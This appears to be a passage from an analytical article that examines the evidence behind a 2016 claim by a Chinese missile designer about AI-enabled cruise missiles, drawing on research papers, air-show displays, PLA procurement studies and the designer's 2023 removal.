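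The timing and the newspaper's state ownership fit the reading that the article was a warning to the Philippines or Vietnam, but everything else behind it is inference. AI was one of the Hiwing Forum's themes, so Wang had an ordinary reason to bring it up. Zhao's article does not mention the South China Sea. More of it is about modular design than AI, and it quotes two people who warn that modular missiles might be complicated, expensive or too slow to assemble. An editor who wanted to frighten either country would probably have cut those quotes. A wish to advertise the academy to its military customers would explain the interview just as well.

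Readings of this kind are also difficult to disprove. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese wargame in which LRASMs sank one of the PLA Navy's own destroyers. *The Humble Brag*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, sees a hint of advanced Chinese electronic warfare in this admission of defeat, and asks what message Beijing meant to send. If analysts can read both a boast and an admission of weakness as signals of strength, the theory will fit almost anything that Chinese media publish. Even if Singh was right about the motive, the claim could still be true, because governments sometimes boast about weapons they really have.

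### Kania's assessment and a changed word

Elsa Kania, an American analyst who reads Chinese, had much more material on the claim than the journalists did. Her 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers the PLA's interest in AI as a whole, with two paragraphs on missiles. She quotes the interview and describes a more detailed presentation by Wang, who was also deputy director of a CASIC laboratory for advanced guidance and control. In it he discussed using AI to manage a missile's mission, flight and controls, and suggested that missiles might gain a degree of "cognition" and the ability to learn.

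The presentation goes well beyond what Wang told China Daily, and it weakens Singh's view of the claim as an empty slogan. Kania still wrote that it was difficult to verify the claims or judge how sophisticated the technology was without credible technical details. But she found it "plausible" that the industry had made "at least initial progress", because CASIC's research had continued steadily since the early 2000s and the Third Academy was recruiting specialists in AI and robotics. This judgement is better founded than the others because it does not depend on the interview.

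Kania's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution reduced the interview to one sentence about an unnamed "senior missile designer", alongside other signs such as the 35th Institute's work on deep learning. She found no direct evidence of a fielded "AI weapon" in the PLA's sense, but she thought several systems came close in function. The lack of evidence did not reassure her, and she wrote that Chinese capabilities "very likely extend well beyond" what open sources reveal. She also warned that state media reports might be meant to mislead. Wang's claim may therefore be misleading, but the lack of public evidence does not disprove it.

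Kania quotes Wang differently in her two papers. In 2017 she quotes him as promising "a very high level of AI and automation", which shortens China Daily's "artificial intelligence" but keeps its meaning. In 2020 "automation" becomes "autonomy". Both papers put the English sentence in quotation marks, so the change is most likely a copying error.

The word matters because, as Kania points out in her own 2020 paper, a weapon can become partly automatic (*zidonghua*) while greater autonomy remains "elusive". In her terms, the change moved Wang's promise from the easier goal to the harder one. It also sharpens her contrast between China's support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and the work of its arms industry. Correcting the sentence would not change her main findings.

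Later writers have copied both versions. *Chinese AI Weapons* (2020), published by the Indian military think tank CENJOWS seven months after Kania's paper, reproduces her passage almost word for word, including "autonomy". The National Interest's *China In Race To Overtake U.S. Military in AI Warfare* has "AI and automation", with the same abbreviation as Kania's 2017 report, which may have been its source.

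## What evidence has appeared since 2016?

Nobody could check Wang's claim in 2016, because he was talking about missiles that did not yet exist. Ten years later, the evidence includes research papers, missiles displayed at parades and trade shows, PLA contract notices, and Wang's career. The research papers are the best guide to whether the academy was really working on AI, but they cannot show that any of the work ended up in a missile.

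### Deep learning at the 35th Institute

In 2015 the 35th Institute took up deep learning, in which a network of many layers of simple calculations learns to recognise things from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Kania writes that the institute has researched how to detect and recognise targets, compress neural networks, and combine data from several radars.

The compression suggests that the institute was thinking about real hardware. A network with 60 million adjustable numbers takes up 240 megabytes at four bytes per number. At one byte per number, it takes up 60 megabytes and usually runs faster, but loses some accuracy. A laboratory could buy a bigger computer instead, but a missile has little room, power or cooling, and its seeker has to work quickly.

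In 2016 the same team organised a contest in "AI-Based Radar Target Classification and Recognition". Companies and universities with AI experience looked for better ways to process radar data for targeting. Kania describes it as the Chinese defence industry's first major event of its kind, but she gives no scores or winners.

The task is hard because a simple radar seeker produces a row of echo strengths, ordered by distance from the missile, rather than a picture. It can separate two reflecting points if their distances from the missile differ by at least *c*/2*B*, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the signal's bandwidth. A bandwidth of 150 MHz gives a resolution of one metre, so a destroyer 155 m long, seen from the bow, appears as about 155 echo strengths, with peaks at the masts and other large structures. From 60 degrees off the bow, the ship's length takes up only about 78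 m of the row, and the peaks crowd together and change height. Hand-written rules would have to allow for every angle, but a neural network can learn the variations if it has enough examples.

Kania relies on two Chinese articles from 2018. One is a China Youth Daily interview with the director of the laboratory, with a headline she translates as "When the missile encounters artificial intelligence". The other is CASIC's own article about how it had started on AI three years earlier, published on the website of the government commission that supervises state-owned companies. The 2015 starting date therefore comes from CASIC's own retrospective account. Xi Jinping had told the PLA to speed up "intelligentization" in his October 2017 speech to the Communist Party congress, so by 2018 a state company had good reason to present itself as an early starter.

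Even so, the contest is hard to dismiss as publicity, since outside companies and universities took part. It also casts some doubt on Wang's claim that Chinese engineers led the world, because an institute that asks outsiders for solutions probably doesn't have all of them itself.

### How well the software works

Papers by other Chinese researchers give some idea of the technology's limits. *Giving Precision Munitions ‘Eyes’ and a ‘Brain’* (Barker, 2021) reviewed 16 Chinese papers on recognising military targets, many of them explicitly meant to help guided weapons. The programs correctly identified military equipment more than 85 per cent of the time. One group reached about 92 per cent in picking out American military aircraft parked beside civilian ones. Accuracy fell for small targets and targets close together.

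Those figures are good enough to help an analyst who checks the results, but no one would check a missile's results. If a seeker wrongly accepted 15 per cent of merchant ships as targets instead of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false match among ten ships would rise from about 40 per cent to about 80. The comparison is rough, because a program's overall accuracy is not the same as its rate of false matches, and a missile could scan each ship more than once. Most of the tests also used pictures from cameras, satellites or aircraft, while the academy's anti-ship missiles mainly use radar.

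The Chinese researchers openly acknowledged these problems and warned that combat would bring difficulties their tests did not include. Several could not find enough pictures of military equipment, and one master's student had to supplement a military image collection with pictures from open sources and label them by hand. Much of the software was foreign and free to download, including YOLO, a program for finding objects in images that began at the University of Washington. Barker concluded that significant obstacles remained before the PLA could use AI to guide precision weapons, though he expected "fire and forget" weapons that assess targets independently to become a threat in the near future.

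One paper in the review dealt directly with how a cruise missile might detect targets on the ground. The program it describes was trained on aerial views of military vehicles. Barker does not connect this paper, or any of the others, with the Third Academy.

More recent work comes closer to the conditions an anti-ship missile would face. *MFA-Net* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that combines radar, infrared and electronic support measures, which are receivers that pick up an enemy's radar and radio signals. Each sensor has its own branch of the network, and a later stage adjusts how much each one counts, so that infrared can be given more weight if a decoy fools the radar.

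Zhang and colleagues also trained the network against deliberate interference. In simplified form, they looked for the parameters *w* that solve

min over *w* of [ max over *d* of *L*(*w*, *x* + *d*) ]

where *x* is the sensor data, *d* is a disturbance of limited size and *L* measures the network's error. The inner step finds the disturbance that confuses the network most, and the outer step adjusts the network to withstand it. This should make the network steadier under jamming, although a disturbance that a computer calculates is not the same thing as a real decoy floating beside a real ship.

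The network scored 0.8531 on an index the researchers devised, ahead of several rival models. The index combines accuracy with resistance to jamming and speed of calculation, so the score does not mean that the network recognised 85 per cent of targets. The abstract mentions no flight test and no link to the academy. The paper is good evidence that Chinese researchers were still treating target recognition in anti-ship missiles as an unsolved problem in 2026, but much weaker evidence about what the academy had solved by then.

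Research on other kinds of missile can easily be confused with the academy's work. *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (Osborn, 2026) discusses a proposal from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics to use neural networks to help hypersonic glide vehicles dodge interceptors. The vehicles are part of the DF-17 and DF-27, which use a ballistic missile's rocket to reach their speed and then glide. Osborn says much of their manoeuvring is programmed before flight. Neither weapon is a cruise missile, and the research is about avoiding defences, not finding a target.

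### Wang's own paper

In August 2020 the same university's journal published an essay by Wang and his colleagues Xiao Zuolin and Zhang Qian on how AI would change the competition for air and space. Wang supplied the central idea and wrote most of the essay. Xiao and Zhang worked at the Beijing Electro-mechanical Engineering Institute, which has the same postcode as the academy and is probably part of it.

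Wang organises the essay around six contests, which he credits to the American analyst Paul Scharre.

| Contest | What AI would contribute, in Wang's view |
|---|---|
| Hiding and finding | Adaptive stealth and cheap decoys for one side, networks of sensors and automatic target detection for the other |
| Understanding and confusion | Decisions shared between people and machines, and autonomous decisions by unmanned systems |
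| Network resilience and degradation | Sorting enemy signals, assessing threats and allocating radio frequencies |
| Hitting and intercepting | Better sensing and control for missiles, and faster identification of the most dangerous targets for defenders |
| Speed of action and of decision | Quicker planning, and missiles that measure their own heat and strain so they can fly closer to their limits |
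| Shaping the perceptions of key groups | Deterrence through fast and accurate action |

Under the second heading, Wang calls for research in two directions. The first is combined human and machine decision-making, which he thinks would improve the command and control of missiles because people are creative and flexible, while machines are fast and precise and do not tire. The second is autonomous decision-making for unmanned systems. His example is LRASM, which he credits with "autonomous search, identification, target selection and precise attack".

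This reading gives LRASM more autonomy than the Pentagon's account, in which people chose the targets. In the 2016 interview, Wang said nothing about missiles choosing targets. Four years later, he cited a missile that he believed did so as an example of technology worth researching. That is closer than anything in the interview to an academy official endorsing target selection by a missile. But Wang was describing an American weapon, and he did not say that the academy was building one like it.

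Wang's footnote for the LRASM claim cites an unrelated news item about the US Army shooting down two cruise missile targets in a test of its air defence system. Several other footnotes have the same problem. The one for intelligent target detection cites a paper on quantum cryptography, and the one for stealthy penetration cites a magazine story about a woman who flew a simulated fighter jet with her mind. The reference list may have slipped out of order during editing. Either way, the LRASM sentence shows what Wang believed but adds nothing to what outsiders know about the missile.

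The essay is about strategy and contains no experiments, test data or named Chinese missiles. Of its 30 references, 23 are in English, most of them American reports and news articles, and two of the seven Chinese ones are about American military plans. The practical examples are also American, such as a University of Missouri program that found anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite images. Wang cites one of the Chinese references, a survey of military deep learning, to support the claim that AI can overcome human limits. Barker cites the same survey's warning that poor samples are a problem because the software has to work with uncertain information.

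Some of the argument follows official doctrine. Wang describes weapons as moving from mechanisation through digitalisation to "intellectualization", nearly the same sequence that CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* finds in Chinese defence writing generally. He concludes that "we have made preparations for the era of intelligent warfare", but does not say what they are. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about Wang's interests from the essay, but almost nothing about his products.

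The academy's information institute was following the same foreign developments. Han and Han (2022), in *Overview of science and technology development in artificial intelligence in 2021*, surveyed a year of AI work in the United States, Russia, Europe and elsewhere, including its uses in air and naval combat. Their survey appeared in the journal Tactical Missile Technology, so its readers presumably included missile engineers. The survey is evidence that the institute paid close attention to other countries' AI, but an organisation trying to catch up would be expected to do the same.

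### Missiles on display

China's military parade in September 2025 emphasized uncrewed vehicles, drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. Cruise missiles also appeared, including the CJ-20A, the YJ-18C and the CJ-1000. The first two have names from missile families that analysts usually attribute to the Third Academy. However, a name is only a clue to who made a missile, and seeing the missile on a truck provides even less evidence about its software.

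China's largest air show, where exhibitors might reveal more because they want customers, opened in Zhuhai on 7 December 2026. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026) describes the unusually large display as intended to promote exports and impress foreign governments and the Chinese public. CASIC brought the CM-401, CM-802B, CM-103 and YJ-12E missiles for its maritime defence section.

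These are not all the academy's work. The CM-802B belongs to the academy's C-802 export family, and the YJ-12E is the export version of the supersonic YJ-12, which probably comes from the academy too. The CM-401, which CASIC first showed in 2018, is a ballistic missile, which is outside the academy's speciality. *China’s aerospace giant stages five major equipment systems at Airshow China* (Deng, 2026) lists all four under CASIC's name without distinguishing between its academies.

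Deng, a reporter for the state-owned Global Times, interviewed two CASIC spokespersons. Mei Yabing, who spoke about maritime defence, said the CM-802 family had gone through successive versions over more than three decades, and wanted visitors to see the missiles as parts of an integrated system. Deng does not mention AI when describing the maritime section, although Wang had made it a selling point for the academy's next generation of missiles ten years earlier.

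The omission is only weak evidence, because Deng's article is a short summary of a large exhibition and CASIC may have said more in its brochures. Export missiles also tend to lack a military's best equipment. If Chinese engineers had built a seeker that could reliably distinguish a destroyer from a container ship, the PLA might well not want it exported.

### What the PLA has been buying

Contract notices have one advantage over interviews and exhibitions: the buyer writes them for suppliers, not foreign readers. The fullest study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 different winners, of which only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research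 institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA were still the leading contractors, even though the government had been encouraging the military to work with newer civilian firms.

That pattern fits CASIC, which is the kind of supplier the PLA has always used, but it does not establish that the academy won a contract for an intelligent missile. The PLA would be unlikely to advertise such a contract, and much of the academy's software probably comes from its own institutes as part of a larger missile order, so a count of public notices will miss both.

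*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers an earlier stage of procurement. It draws on thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, with a focus on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. A request shows that the PLA wants something, but it may never draw a satisfactory proposal. The requests covered every domain of warfare, and the same researchers have described PLA work on AI for tracking ships and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, The Decoder reports.

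Ship tracking could matter more to a cruise missile than AI in its seeker, because a fresh position late in the flight leaves the seeker little sea to search. If software on the ground could identify a destroyer in satellite images and send its position to the missile quickly enough, an ordinary seeker might be sufficient. The PLA would then have an AI-enabled strike without needing much AI in the missile, as long as jamming did not cut the link.

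An earlier CSET study found that only about 1.9 per cent of the PLA's public contracts from April to November 2020 had to do with AI or autonomy, but it estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on such systems. The PLA's priorities appeared to include navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles, which draw on some of the same techniques as a missile seeker. The study also found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about AI. Its figures are now six years old and predate most of the recent progress in AI.

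### Wang's removal

On 27 December 2023, the leadership of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, revoked the membership of three defence executives. They were Wang Changqing, by then a deputy general manager of CASIC; Wu Yansheng, chairman of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation; and Liu Shiquan, chairman of the arms maker Norinco. The conference formalised Wang's removal in March 2024 and gave no reason.

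This is very probably the designer from the China Daily interview. Chinese sources write both names as 王长青, and both men worked for CASIC. In the 2020 essay, Wang gave the academy as a whole as his employer, while his co-authors gave an institute. This suggests that he had moved from running a department into the academy's management, a plausible step before a post at the parent company. Still, the identification rests on a shared name and a plausible career.

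His removal came during a wider purge. Two days later China's legislature announced it had expelled nine generals, several of them from the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the US Defense Department counted at least 15 senior officers and defence executives who lost their posts between July and December 2023, and linked the removals to corruption investigations. Wang's removal may well be connected to the others, but this is a guess because no reason was given for it.

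If the trouble was fraud in weapons procurement, some missiles might perform worse than their makers promised. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence findings of such problems, including missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that did not open properly. Those faults were in the Rocket Force's ballistic missiles and silos, and have no obvious connection with the seeker of an anti-ship missile. Engineers can also be competent even if their managers are corrupt.

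Wang's removal also does not show that he exaggerated in 2016. He could have been removed for financial dishonesty or after losing a political struggle, and neither would establish whether his claims about missiles were true. The 35th Institute's research on target recognition did not depend on him alone. The clearest consequence may be that outsiders will find the subject harder to follow, because Wang was the academy's most prominent public voice on AI and purged officials rarely give interviews.
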